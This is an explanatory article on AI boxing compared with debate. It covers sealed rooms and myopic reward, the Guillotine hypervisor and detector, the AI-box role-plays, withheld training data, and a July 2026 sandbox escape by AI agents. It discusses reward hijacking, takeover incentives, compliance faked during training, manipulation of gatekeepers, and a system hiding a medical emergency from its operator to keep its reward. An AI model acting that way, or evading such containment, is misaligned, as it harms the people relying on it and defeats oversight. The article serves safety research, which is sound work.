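# Isolating AI systems compared with debate and other interaction-based safety schemes

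## What isolation and interaction-based schemes each try to do

Isolation and debate are two approaches to getting useful work out of an AI system that its developers do not fully trust. Isolation, also called boxing, means running the system so that it can affect the world only through a few chosen channels. Debate is one of several interaction-based schemes, which seek safe or correct output through structured exchanges between AI systems and a human judge. Researchers designed both approaches for systems more capable than their overseers, who may be unable to tell whether an answer is good by reading it. The two can be combined, since a debate can take place on an isolated computer. But their supporters expect harm to come from different sources, and a measure that addresses one source can fail to address another.

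### Channels and restrictions

A channel is any path, intended or not, by which information passes between the system and the outside. Examples include the text on a screen, a network cable, and a memory stick that a technician carries between machines. Developers can restrict a system's network access, outputs and inputs independently.

The strictest limit on network access is an air gap, which means that a computer has no network connection to the outside world. A sandbox is an isolated environment enforced by software. It is weaker than physical separation because the underlying machine may still have connections and the protection depends on the quality of the code that enforces it. Much of the technical literature, which also uses the words "containment" and "confinement", is about software barriers. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy describe a container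 for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to solve more or less any solvable problem) as an addition to the software the system runs on, meant to stop the system from breaking conditions that its developers rely on.

A computer behind an air gap can still display output on a screen, so limiting that output requires a separate measure. Developers might allow text up to a fixed length, or only a yes or a no. An AI system that only answers questions is called an oracle, and an oracle limited to yes or no gives out one bit per answer. Such tight limits make the system less useful, since a one-bit answer can't convey something like a research plan.

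The case for restricting inputs is less intuitive. A system that knows a lot about people can predict how they will react to what it writes, so limiting what it learns may also limit how much it can influence them. Here too, the restriction can make the system less useful. A system that has seen no medical data, for example, will not contribute much to medicine.

### Reward, episodes and power

Besides what a system is able to do, the subject also covers what it has reason to do. Arguments about this usually assume reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn it a high numerical reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, break the plan into steps. Developers construct a reward signal that expresses their satisfaction, then design an algorithm that learns to maximise expected reward. The last step,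 which is the fragile one, is to make sure that doing the intended task earns more reward than anything else would.

Suppose a hospital asks such a system for a cancer research proposal. An operator, the person who converses with the system and rewards it, reads each draft and enters a score between 0 and 1. The system can earn high scores by writing a good proposal or by taking control of the scoring. If it could neutralise everyone able to interfere with it, and then fix its own reward at 1 for as long as it runs, it would collect more reward than any honest proposal could earn. Cohen and colleagues call this reward hijacking and regard it as the correct behaviour for a reward maximiser.

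The same move would help a system working on a task unrelated to cancer, such as designing a bridge. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek power because it helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an influential statement of it in 2008. The thesis concerns what would be useful to a goal-directed agent, and whether the systems developers actually train have goals of this kind is a separate question.

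How useful power would be also depends on the period over which the system counts its reward. An episode is a bounded stretch of interaction whose total reward is all the system tries to maximise. If episode $i$ has $m$ steps, and $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$, the system chooses its actions so as to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}$$

and gives no weight to reward in any later episode. Researchers call a system of this kind myopic. If the hospital's operator enters twenty scores in an episode, the most the system can ever be playing for is 20. That is a much smaller prize than a lifetime of perfect scores, though a small prize is still worth hijacking if the system can manage it before the episode ends. A myopic system loses its reason to seek power in the outside world only if such power would arrive too late to affect the score.

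### Reach and incentive

A system's reach is what it can affect, regardless of its goals, and its incentives are what its rewards give it reason to do. Isolation can shrink a system's reach, change its incentives, or both, and neither effect implies the other.

If the hospital unplugs the network cable and changes nothing else, the system can affect less of the outside world, but its incentives stay roughly the same. Power outside the room would be just as useful as before to a system that counts reward over its whole lifetime, and the system would now also have a reason to get past the barrier. If the hospital instead left the cable in place and somehow arranged the scoring so that no event outside the room could ever alter it, the system could still affect the outside world but would have no reason to.

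Cohen and colleagues try to get both effects from a single physical barrier. In their design, the operator sits in a sealed room with the computer, and opening the door ends the episode, so the system has received all its rewards before its output can affect anything outside. They call the resulting system unambitious, meaning that it has no reason to seek power outside the room. An unambitious system is not necessarily honest, and because it is indifferent to the outside world, it has no reason to prevent harm there.

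### Whether the answer is right

A system could be both confined and unambitious and still give the hospital a worthless proposal. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their system has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise correctness. They also expect that, given enough relevant data, the system would learn to predict the effects of cancer treatments well enough to propose groundbreaking research, even if the human who helped train it had no particular talent for the subject. If they are right, the operator is least able to check the proposals that are most valuable to the hospital. The hospital cannot avoid this problem by removing the operator, because an automatic scorer works for simple tasks but a promising research agenda needs a person to evaluate it. Cohen and colleagues say that this person is there to widen the range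 of tasks, not as a safety measure.

Interaction-based schemes start from this problem. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observe that people can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and can judge others they couldn't perform, such as a robot's backflip. On harder tasks, such as the cancer proposal, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. The scheme depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

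*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) groups debate with two closely related schemes, factored cognition and iterated distillation and amplification. In factored cognition, a person splits a difficult task into manageable pieces. In amplification, as Irving and colleagues describe it, a person breaks a question into subquestions, the AI system answers them, the person assembles the full answer, and the system then learns from the result.

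Debate and other interaction-based schemes are mainly ways of training a system. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the goal of debate is an accurate training signal on questions too hard for humans to judge directly. Irving and colleagues note that after training, developers can use a debater's opening answer without running the rest of the debate. Unlike an air gap, which changes the environment a system runs in, debate changes what the system is rewarded for. A hospital could follow the rules of debate while training two debaters with unrestricted internet access.

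### One proposal, three questions

The hospital therefore needs to ask whether its system can act outside its isolated environment, whether it has a reason to, and whether its answer is right.

An air gap does not reduce the system's reach to zero, because its proposal still leaves the building. If a laboratory runs the experiments the proposal recommends, the system has affected the world through the laboratory's staff, using a channel that the hospital opened on purpose.

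The answer to the second question depends on when the operator enters the score. The hospital could wait two years for the results of a trial and reward the system according to how the patients fared. This would measure quality far better than the operator's first impression, but it would also make the reward depend on events outside the room, which gives the system a reason to influence them. Scoring the proposal on the spot removes that reason, but it also rewards whatever looks good to the operator on the day. A change that improves incentives can thus make correctness harder to secure, which is a large part of why someone who favours a sealed room might want a debate inside it.

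The hospital can infer little about the other two from correctness. A system with strong reason to seek power might write an excellent proposal if excellent proposals persuade people to give it more freedom.

### Origins

The modern argument about boxing dates back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in 2002. Many people first responded to the prospect of dangerous AI by suggesting that its makers could keep it on an isolated machine and talk to it through a terminal. Yudkowsky replied that "a transhuman", meaning a mind well beyond the human level, "can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". To demonstrate this, he staged role-plays over text chat in which he played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper with the power to release it. According to LessWrong, a community site largely about reasoning and AI risk, he and another player, Justin Corwin, persuaded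 gatekeepers to release them many times, but not every time.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a more thorough kind of box, a simulated world from which nothing leaks out. Developers would watch the systems inside and decide whether it was safe to give them access to the real world. Chalmers then argued that a perfectly leakproof world is impossible or at least pointless, because observing it lets information out. He added that developers would also have to stop information about themselves from leaking in. Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, addressed this challenge, which he called the AI confinement problem, and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. Also in 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published an analysis of how people might control and use an oracle.

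Debate, proposed in 2018, came instead from research on how to train systems on goals too complicated to write down. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, also shared the older worry about giving a system a text channel to a human. They cite Yudkowsky on the danger and suggest keeping each debater's statements short. A year later, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter combined the two lines of work by using ideas from debate inside their sealed room.

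The subject has since gained some practical urgency. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped an environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The main positions

Yudkowsky is the most pessimistic about isolation. He argues that the conversation that makes a boxed system useful is also enough for it to escape. The summary on LessWrong is nearly as pessimistic, describing long-term confinement of an AGI as unlikely to work, though it says that attempts may add some safety during development. Chalmers thought it almost certainly impossible to confine a superintelligence that wanted to leave, but thought confinement more promising for the less capable systems that would come first.

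People who work on containment mostly do not dispute this. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy agree that containment is not a long-term solution. They want to use it to test and develop systems with more robust safety properties, such as value learning (the system learns what humans value and furthers it) and corrigibility (the system lets people correct it). In 2012, Yampolskiy had similarly offered his own protocol as something that might delay harm while people benefited from the technology.

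Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter want isolation to do more than contain a system. They argue that the right room, combined with a myopic learner, removes the system's motive to seek outside power, so safety no longer depends entirely on the strength of the walls. Their proof relies on explicit assumptions and describes behaviour in the limit, after the system has learned from many episodes. They also accept that nobody could run the algorithm as it stands, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, repeats that the design is not practical.

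Irving, Christiano and Amodei hope that competition between debaters will produce honest answers. If this works, they expect the answers to go well beyond what the judge could have worked out alone, and the systems to be about as strong as ones trained without safety measures. They think experiments are needed to find out whether it works, and they expect developers to need other methods alongside debate even if the experiments go well.

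The two groups disagree over how bad it is for a system to fool the person reading its output. Cohen and colleagues hold that deception by an unambitious system is not a dangerous failure, because people can discover the faulty answer, learn from it and try again. Irving and colleagues write that successful lies "could be disastrous". They disagree partly because they count different things as danger. Cohen and colleagues mean threats to humanity's existence, and a bad cancer trial could kill patients without posing such a threat. They also disagree because Cohen and colleagues assume that the lying system is in a sealed room and has nothing to gain outside it, which Irving and colleagues cannot take for granted.

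## The case for isolation as a limit on reach

A system can harm people only through some chain of causes that runs from the computer to them. Developers build the computer and choose what to connect to it, so they can cut most of these chains before they switch the system on. If they could cut all of them, the system would have no effect on the outside world, even if its goal were to seize power. By this argument, developers can make a system safe without first solving alignment, the problem of giving a system the goals its makers intend.

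Isolation is also easier to check than a model's goals. In *Guillotine*, a design for confining powerful AI models, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) point out that large models have hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and that people cannot directly understand how these relate to one another. Current methods for explaining a model's reasoning are fragile, and a model can fake compliance during training and act differently afterwards. By contrast, developers can look to see whether a cable is plugged in. Mickens and colleagues still want developers to work on alignment, but they want isolation as well, in case training has failed and nobody has noticed.

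The argument covers accidents as well as malice. *The AGI Containment Problem* describes a very capable system whose only goal is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. The system would treat a bug in the game as one more feature of its world. By exploiting bugs, it might achieve scores that no ordinary player could and eventually reach the server on which the game runs, even though nobody would have called its goal dangerous. A container that keeps the system inside the game protects people even if no one foresaw the problem. It also helps with testing, because the tests that would show whether a system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe.

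In its pure form the argument is hard to fault, but a completely isolated system would be useless. A hospital that wants a cancer research proposal needs the system to affect the world, if only by giving a doctor something to read. In practice, supporters of isolation defend the weaker claim that developers can limit the damage a system can do, whatever its goals, by reducing its channels to a few and making each one narrow enough to watch. How much damage remains possible depends on what each restriction leaves open.

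### What an air gap removes and what it leaves

An air gap prevents the harms that an AI system could cause without human help. A system with no network connection cannot copy itself to distant computers, buy computing power or write to strangers, and outsiders cannot steal it or send it instructions over the internet. Almost anything that leaves must pass through a person or an object that a person carries, which is slower and gives someone a chance to intervene.

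An air gap still leaves many channels open. The hospital's staff read the output. Technicians bring in medical data, install updates and replace failed disks, and each visit opens a channel while it lasts. *The AGI Containment Problem* adds that developers may accidentally create connections while working around a technical problem, and that computers emit radio signals, which few organisations outside the military shield against. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* expects an advanced system to need many computers in one data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet, so developers would also have a sizeable internal network to secure.

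Developers also need to be able to trust what they observe inside the gap, since they often isolate a system in order to test it. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy therefore set six requirements for a container in *The AGI Containment Problem*:

- It blocks unintended channels into and out of the system.
- It protects log files and debugging information, so that a programmer who inspects the system sees the computation it really performed.
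- It supports reliable checks, including tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down when it does something it should not. The system must be unable to remove the tripwires or study them closely.
- It makes runs reproducible, so that the same inputs give the same result and developers can investigate odd behaviour.
- It lets developers restore the hardware to a clean state after each test.
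- It stops tests that run at the same time from passing information to each other.

An air gap helps mainly with the first of these. It would not help a hospital whose system had altered the record of its own behaviour or left information on a disk for its next run.

In 2016 no available software met all six requirements, though Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy thought that developers could build a container largely from existing parts. The following year they reported in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that critical flaws had been found within the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they looked at. They propose stacking different kinds of barriers, so that a flaw in one exposes only the next, and putting alarms in the outer layers to detect a partial escape.

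The barriers should differ so that a single flaw doesn't defeat them all. If each of three barriers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Three copies of the same product would share the same flaw, so the combined figure would stay near one in ten. Even with dissimilar barriers, one in a thousand is too low, because a single capable system would be probing all of them.

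### The Guillotine design

Guillotine applies this layered approach to the whole installation, from the processor to legal rules. It is a hypervisor, which normally means software that runs other software inside a controlled environment and controls what it can use. Mickens and colleagues extend the term to four layers, only one of which is software. They assume that the model has finished training, that it may be actively malicious, and that it may try to work out how its confinement operates in order to defeat it.

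The lowest layer is the hardware. On an ordinary processor, the hypervisor shares components with the software it supervises, and those components can reveal traces of what the hypervisor is doing. Guillotine gives the hypervisor and the model separate processor cores and memory, with no wiring through which the model's cores could read the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor does have wiring to the model's hardware, so it can pause the model, examine and change its state, run it one step at a time or cut its power. It can also lock the model's memory so that the model cannot create or rewrite program code while it runs, which is meant to prevent it from improving itself. Before anyone loads a model, the control terminal verifies that the hardware and the hypervisor are genuine. People also inspect the building periodically for tampering and for new equipment that the model might have persuaded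 a technician to install.

The software hypervisor sits above the hardware. The model cannot operate a network card, a disk or even a graphics processor directly. Instead, it writes a request to a small shared area of memory. The hypervisor checks whether the request is reasonable and, if so, carries it out and returns the result. The hypervisor can therefore record, alter or refuse every input and output. Because this software has little else to do, it can be short, and Mickens and colleagues want its programmers to prove mathematically that it contains no bugs of certain kinds. When it connects to another computer, it identifies itself as the hypervisor for a potentially dangerous model. It refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors so that confined models cannot cooperate to improve one another.

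A separate program, the misbehaviour detector, monitors the model and can request tighter confinement. The third layer, which is physical, enforces the most drastic of the six confinement levels.

| Level | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| Standard | It can receive any input and send any output that the hypervisor passes |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its inputs or outputs, or records more of its activity |
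| Severed | It loses all contact with the outside but keeps running, so that staff can examine it |
| Offline | Machinery cuts the power and disconnects the cables, reversibly |
| Decapitation | Machinery damages the cables, and people must replace them by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation |

Seven administrators control the isolation level. Any three can tighten it, but loosening it takes five. A model that had persuaded four of the seven could not get itself released, and the remaining three could still shut it down. The hypervisor can tighten the level on its own but can never loosen it. If the hypervisor and the control terminal stop receiving regular signals from each other, the system goes offline.

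The top layer is regulation, because a container protects nobody if developers don't use it. Mickens and colleagues want the law to require Guillotine-style confinement for models that pose systemic risk, a category that already exists in the European Union's AI Act. Inspectors would visit in person, as they do to verify nuclear arms treaties. Mickens and colleagues accept that these measures make a model more expensive to run, and suggest reducing the legal liability of companies that comply.

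Guillotine is a design on paper, and Mickens and colleagues call their discussion necessarily speculative because the systems they have in mind did not exist when they wrote. The design also loses part of the appeal of the simple argument for isolation, because at the standard level the network cable stays connected and the model's messages reach the outside world unless the hypervisor or the detector blocks them. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a sealed component that others will supply, but they include it among the parts that must work for the design to be safe. If the detector fails to recognise a harmful message, the separate cores and the voting rules will not stop it. The hospital would have a very good off switch, but someone or something would still have to judge when to use it. An air gap requires less judgement, but the system then cannot use the internet at all.

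### How much an answer can carry

With either arrangement, the system still produces answers. Developers can limit these by length, and information theory gives them a way to measure the limit. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among $N$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 N$ bits. Suppose the hospital writes a numbered list of 1,000 possible answers and lets the system reply only with a number. The reply carries

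$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ bits}.$$

A page of English has about 3,000 characters. Each carries roughly one bit of information, far less than a random letter would, because a reader can guess much of a sentence from what came before. The page therefore carries about 3,000 bits, 300 times as much as the numbered reply.

The difference in what the system could express is much larger than 300 to 1. Ten bits can select one of about a thousand messages, while 3,000 bits can select one of $2^{3000}$, or about $10^{903}$. Before the system runs, the hospital's staff could read all 1,000 listed answers in 17 hours, at a minute each, and strike out any that would be dangerous to act on. The worst the system could then do with one reply is choose the worst entry the staff had approved. The staff can't review every possible page of free text in advance, so they have to judge the page after the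 system has written it. Whether anyone can protect the person who reads it is a separate problem.

Even a one-bit message can have a large effect, such as telling a city to evacuate. The hospital is protected because its staff wrote every possible message and checked what would follow from each, which they can do only when there are few messages.

The count also has to cover everything the system sends over its lifetime. Three hundred numbered replies carry as much information as one page, so a hospital that asks one question a day would exceed that amount within a year. The count must also include anything else the reader can observe, such as when a reply appears. The hospital can address this by releasing replies on a fixed schedule. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* places a small number of yes-or-no answers, securely shuffled before anyone sees them, among the strictest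 forms of containment.

Most useful work requires more output than this limit allows. Ten bits are enough to identify which of 1,000 known compounds a laboratory should test next, and a good choice could be very valuable, since the laboratory can check the result for itself. But the system could not explain why that compound was promising, suggest one missing from the list, or design a trial. The approach works best when people can already list the options but find it hard to choose between them, and it is of little use when the hard part is thinking of an option.

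A tight limit would also hinder developers, who need to see inside a system to improve it. A one-megabyte log file holds 8 million bits, so a ten-bit limit on answers achieves little if an engineer reads the log every morning. *The AGI Containment Problem* suggests that beyond some level of intelligence people should not hold two-way conversations with an untrusted system, and that at a still higher level they should treat even logs and performance figures with great care. Closer monitoring therefore gives the system a wider channel to whoever monitors it. Automation can partly relieve this problem. Guillotine's detector can examine a model's whole internal state and pass on only a verdict, so a person receives a bit or two instead of millions. The risk then moves to the detector, because it is exposed to the whole internal state.

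### Chalmers's argument against a perfect seal

Chalmers's objection to a leakproof simulated world applies to all these limits. Developers cannot reduce them to zero, because observing the systems inside lets information out. Nobody could observe a world with no leaks, so nobody would have a reason to build one.

The leak matters because the developers presumably keep some means of giving the systems more access to the real world, which many of the benefits they hope for require. A system that knew this and could talk to them might describe the diseases it would cure to persuade them to let it out. Chalmers thought a system far beyond human intelligence would understand human psychology well enough to succeed. He did not think banning conversation would be enough, because a system that had read human texts could model its observers and behave, inside its own world, in whatever way would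 lead them to release it.

That is why he wanted developers to keep information about themselves from leaking into the simulated world. They can't prevent this leakage entirely either, because they designed that world, and a sufficiently intelligent inhabitant might learn something about them from its design.

Chalmers's argument shows that some information gets out, but the case for isolation doesn't depend on letting none out. The hospital with its numbered list already accepts that ten bits get out, and relies on having checked every outcome they could lead to. The argument is much stronger against richer channels, such as a simulated world that observers watch for months, where nobody can list the possible observations in advance. Chalmers still thought perfect isolation was worth approximating. He expected at least an initial period in which people could observe early systems without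 giving them control, and he considered a virtual world almost certainly safer than a physical body.

### Withholding knowledge

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* observes that the developers of an AI system choose all the data it learns from. This gives them a better chance of keeping information from the system than most security engineers have of keeping a design secret. Engineers distrust security that depends on such secrecy, because the secret usually gets out. Developers might leave out personal details about the research team, books on psychology and negotiation, and manuals for the equipment that the system runs on. Omitting the personal details and books makes it harder for the system to influence people, and omitting the manuals makes it harder for it to get past the barriers.

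The most ambitious proposal of this sort is to raise AI systems in a simulated historical or fantasy world that contains nothing modern. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) calls such a world a simbox. The agents would learn to cooperate and compete there, but would have no words for computers or simulations. Magic would replace technology, so that developers could see whether an agent is inventive enough to master a complicated system and what it does with the power it gains. In one suggested ending, the winning agent must choose between giving up its own life to revive all the others and ruling forever over a world without them. Human judges would score altruism without the agents' knowledge. For most agents, no more than a few bits of information, such as the final score, would leave the simulation.

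Cannell's main argument that this arrangement is safe is that ability depends on knowledge. If Einstein had grown up in a village around 400 BCE, he might at best have become another Plato, and more probably a farmer. By the same reasoning, an agent whose design could support superhuman intelligence would remain harmless while it had only a villager's knowledge. Cannell thinks a system that has absorbed much of the internet and knows it is in a simulation could be difficult to contain. Today's leading language models learn from internet data, so a developer could not place one of them in a simbox and would have to train a new system instead.

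Cannell argues that starting again is less wasteful than it sounds, because the aim is to test designs, not to use the individual agents. Developers already do many exploratory training runs before the one that produces a finished system. If they did $N$ such runs inside simulations, they would need only one more outside, for a total of $N+1$. This holds only if runs in a fantasy world teach developers as much as the ordinary runs they replace. Nobody will have tested the system that people finally use, either. It shares a design with the agents that behaved well, but it has learned from real-world data and will know things they did not. Cannell hopes that many tests at different scales will reveal regularities that let developers predict how it will behave.

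The tests also have a weakness, which Cannell discusses at length. An agent that believes in a god who rewards good conduct after death has a selfish reason to be kind, and the judges could not tell its kindness from altruism. Human societies have repeatedly developed such beliefs, so the designers of a simbox would need to invent cultures and religions in which nobody expects to be rewarded or punished for how they treated others.

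*The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* (Variengien, Segerie and Claybrough, 2024) makes a more modest proposal. It suggests translating a large body of real scientific writing into Sumerian, a language dead for about 4,000 years, and training a "scientist" system only on that translation. A less capable "reporter" system would translate the scientist's output into English only when it concerned medical research. The hospital's staff would deal only with the reporter, so the scientist would have to trick the reporter before it could manipulate them. If the scientist escaped, it would struggle to influence people online, and any Sumerian outside the study of ancient texts would reveal its presence.

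Variengien and colleagues offer the scheme as one imperfect layer among several for systems around the human level, and do not vouch for its exact form. They chose Sumerian because it is unrelated to any living language and, they guess, fewer than a thousand people know it well. In the comments on the essay, one reader notes that developers increasingly monitor systems by reading their written reasoning, which translation would make less clear. Another worries that the reporter would pass on a proposal that was entirely about medicine but had side effects that served some hidden aim. A third points out that a system's knowledge of physics or computer security can make it dangerous even if it never speaks to anyone.

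This last comment points to a limit of the scheme, which is that changing the language makes it harder for the scientist to talk to people but removes none of the facts in the scientific texts. *STEM AI*, one of the approaches reviewed in Hubinger's (2020) *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, changes the subject matter instead. Developers would train a system only on mathematics, science and engineering, keep it from modelling human beings, and use tools that examine its internal workings to check that it isn't modelling them. Such a system might design a better battery without knowing how to flatter the engineer who asked for it.

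Hubinger's main worry about usefulness is that the resulting system would be narrow. He writes that the competitiveness of narrow systems depends on whether truly general ones are feasible and economically necessary. Developers have since built general systems and sold them to a very large public, so a company that chose the narrow route would be giving up a product its rivals already sell. The restriction would cause problems sooner for the hospital. Cancer research involves patients, who have to agree to trials, describe their symptoms and remember their pills, and a system that could not think about people would miss much of this.

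### How much a system can infer from little

All these proposals assume that a system will not work out what its developers have left out. Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, attacks this assumption with a story. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second, and over about seven weeks they transmit a grid of 4,194,304 bits. Another grid arrives ten years later, and then more. A humanity somewhat cleverer than the real one sets its best minds to the puzzle. They conclude that the grids are pictures of a world with five dimensions, deduce its physics, and then guess at the psychology of the slow-witted aliens who are sending them. Humanity is living in a simulation that the aliens run. By the end people have escaped, and the aliens, for whom only a few days have passed, never suspected anything.

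The story puts the readers inside the box. Yudkowsky agrees that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it, but argues that the limit is far higher than people imagine. One more bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. Ten bits can therefore at best narrow the possibilities by a factor of about a thousand, while one of the grids could in principle narrow them by a factor of $2^{4194304}$. By this measure, even a small file can carry a great deal of information. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

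In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) disputes the example. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. No webcam could detect the attraction. It would show two apples falling side by side without drawing together, which looks like evidence that objects do not attract one another. To explain the fall by gravity, the system would have to suppose an unseen object about $10^{25}$ times heavier than anything in view, with its centre one to ten million times farther away. It would be simpler to suppose that things accelerate downwards. More footage would not help much, because the two-thousandth frame repeats what the earlier ones showed. Physicists settled such questions with instruments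 built to isolate one effect at a time.

titotal then reveals that the pictures of an apple and of grass that accompany the essay are computer graphics, and that the programs behind them contain no theory of gravity. No amount of intelligence could extract general relativity from them because it is not there. This favours simulated worlds in particular. An agent in a simbox might learn the rules of its own world perfectly and still know nothing of the physics of the computer underneath. On the other hand, titotal concedes that no real system would have to work from two or three frames, and doubts that anyone will find the limits of such a system very reassuring.

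Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they first appear to. Yudkowsky accepts that nothing can be learned about a quantity from data uncorrelated with it, and says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would never come near to using its data with full efficiency. titotal accepts that a capable system would learn from the same data much faster than people do. How well isolation works depends on whether the training data contain traces of what developers want to hide, and the proposals differ greatly in this respect. A system could learn little about mathematicians from pure mathematics, although their notation and choice of problems may reveal something. It could learn much more about people from medical research in Sumerian, which covers human bodies, fears and habits. A simbox can hide the modern world, but its agents must live among others with somewhat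 humanlike minds so that developers can test them for altruism, and this gives them plenty of practice at understanding and influencing such minds. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* makes the more general point that a system cannot learn what people value without information that would also help it manipulate them.

titotal's point about instruments also has a less comfortable side for the hospital. If a system cannot deduce much without well-chosen experiments, its ignorance lasts only as long as nobody runs experiments for it. A hospital that carries out the trials its system proposes, and then feeds back the results so that the next proposal will be better, is supplying observations that the system itself designed.

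## The case for isolation as a way to remove the motive for power

A limit on an AI system's reach has to keep working for as long as the system would gain by getting past it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter try to remove that gain with Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a myopic learner in a sealed room. They argue that such a system would keep to its task even if it knew everything and could see exactly how to take over the world.

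### The room and the door

At each step, BoMAI prints text of limited length on a screen. The operator reads it, enters a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside. Its operating system is formally verified, meaning its programmers have proved mathematically that it meets its specification.

The room has one door. When the operator presses a button, the episode ends and the system receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Only then does the door open so the operator can leave. A time limit ends the episode if nobody presses the button. The door locks again when an operator comes in and starts the next episode.

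Isolating an AI and its operator in a room can remove the AI's motive for power only if nothing inside affects the outside world while the door is shut, so the room has to block sound and vibration as well as radio signals. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass chamber for the operator inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage around them to stop radio waves. The computer sits in the wall of the inner shell, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the machine. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the installation erases the computer's memory and blows itself up. Cohen and colleagues think the operator's job would still be much less dangerous than a coal miner's or an astronaut's, and that a nation or a large company could afford the room. They aim to keep the information that gets out below a chosen number of bits rather than eliminate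 it, and they leave part of the engineering unsolved.

### A worked example

Suppose the hospital runs episodes of 10 steps, and honest work on a research proposal earns a reward of 0.6 a step, or 6 in all. If the door opens after step 4, the system keeps the 2.4 it has earned and gets nothing for the other six steps. The system therefore loses 3.6 if its plan requires the operator to go out and do something, however well the plan turns out.

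Now remove the door and let the system count its reward over 1,000 steps. Honest work earns 600. Suppose that after step 4 the system can attempt a takeover with a 70% chance of success. Success brings a reward of 1 at each of the remaining 996 steps, and failure brings nothing. The attempt has an expected reward of

$$2.4 + 0.7 \times 996 = 699.6,$$

which beats honest work by almost 100. With these numbers the attempt pays whenever its chance of success is above 60%.

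The door and the short horizon are both necessary. The table applies the same 70% chance to four arrangements. Its assumptions are that without a door, a successful takeover yields reward from the next step, while with a door, a takeover can begin only once the door has opened and yields reward from the next episode.

| Arrangement | Honest work | Takeover attempt after step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No door, system counts 1,000 steps | 600 | 699.6 |
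| No door, system counts 10 steps | 6 | 6.6 |
| Door, system counts 100 episodes of 10 steps | 600 | 695.4 |
| Door, system counts one episode of 10 steps | 6 | 2.4 |

With a short horizon but no door, the system can still gain a little reward from a quick enough takeover. If there is a door but the horizon is not short, the system loses six steps of reward, which it can easily recover in the 99 episodes that follow. Only a door and a short horizon together make the attempt a net loss, even if success were certain.

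The system still has a motive to manipulate the operator's judgement. If it could fool the operator into entering 1 at every step, it would earn a reward of 10 instead of 6, all before the door opened. Cohen and colleagues accept this, and claim only that any power BoMAI seeks lies within the box. Cohen had at first called the system "benign". Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected to the word in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen's 2019 forum post presenting the design. Dai argued that such a system would manipulate its operator's mind for reward if it could, and suggested "unambitious" instead.

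### The medical emergency

Dai also noticed that the door gives the system a motive it would not otherwise have. Suppose the operator feels ill after step 4, describes the symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If they do, saying so sends the operator out of the door and leaves the system with 2.4. If the system says no, the operator stays and it can earn the other 3.6, so it would say no. A system with no goals in the outside world could therefore still let its operator come to serious harm.

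Cohen replied that BoMAI can take on only tasks whose success the operator can score without leaving the room. It can take on the task of giving an answer that sounds plausible to the operator, but not that of giving the true answer to a difficult question. This explains the behaviour but does not prevent it. Dai later suggested letting the operator enter a single total reward for the episode at any time, which would partly remove the system's incentive to keep the operator there. In the example, the operator could enter 6 for the warning and then go and find a doctor. This helps only if the operator believes the warning and thinks to reward it before leaving.

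### The causal diagram

Cohen and colleagues express the argument as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. During an episode, arrows run from the system's action to the state of the room, and from the room to the system's next observation and reward. Arrows connect the room and the outside world only between episodes, when the door can open. Any path from an action through the outside world to a reward therefore ends in a later episode, whose rewards the system doesn't count.

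The diagram does not limit what the system can know. The operator brings in knowledge from outside, and Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced system to infer that an outside world exists without observing it. BoMAI therefore differs from proposals to train a system in a fantasy world or in Sumerian, which protect people only while the system stays ignorant. A hospital could give BoMAI all its medical data without giving it a reason to seek power outside.

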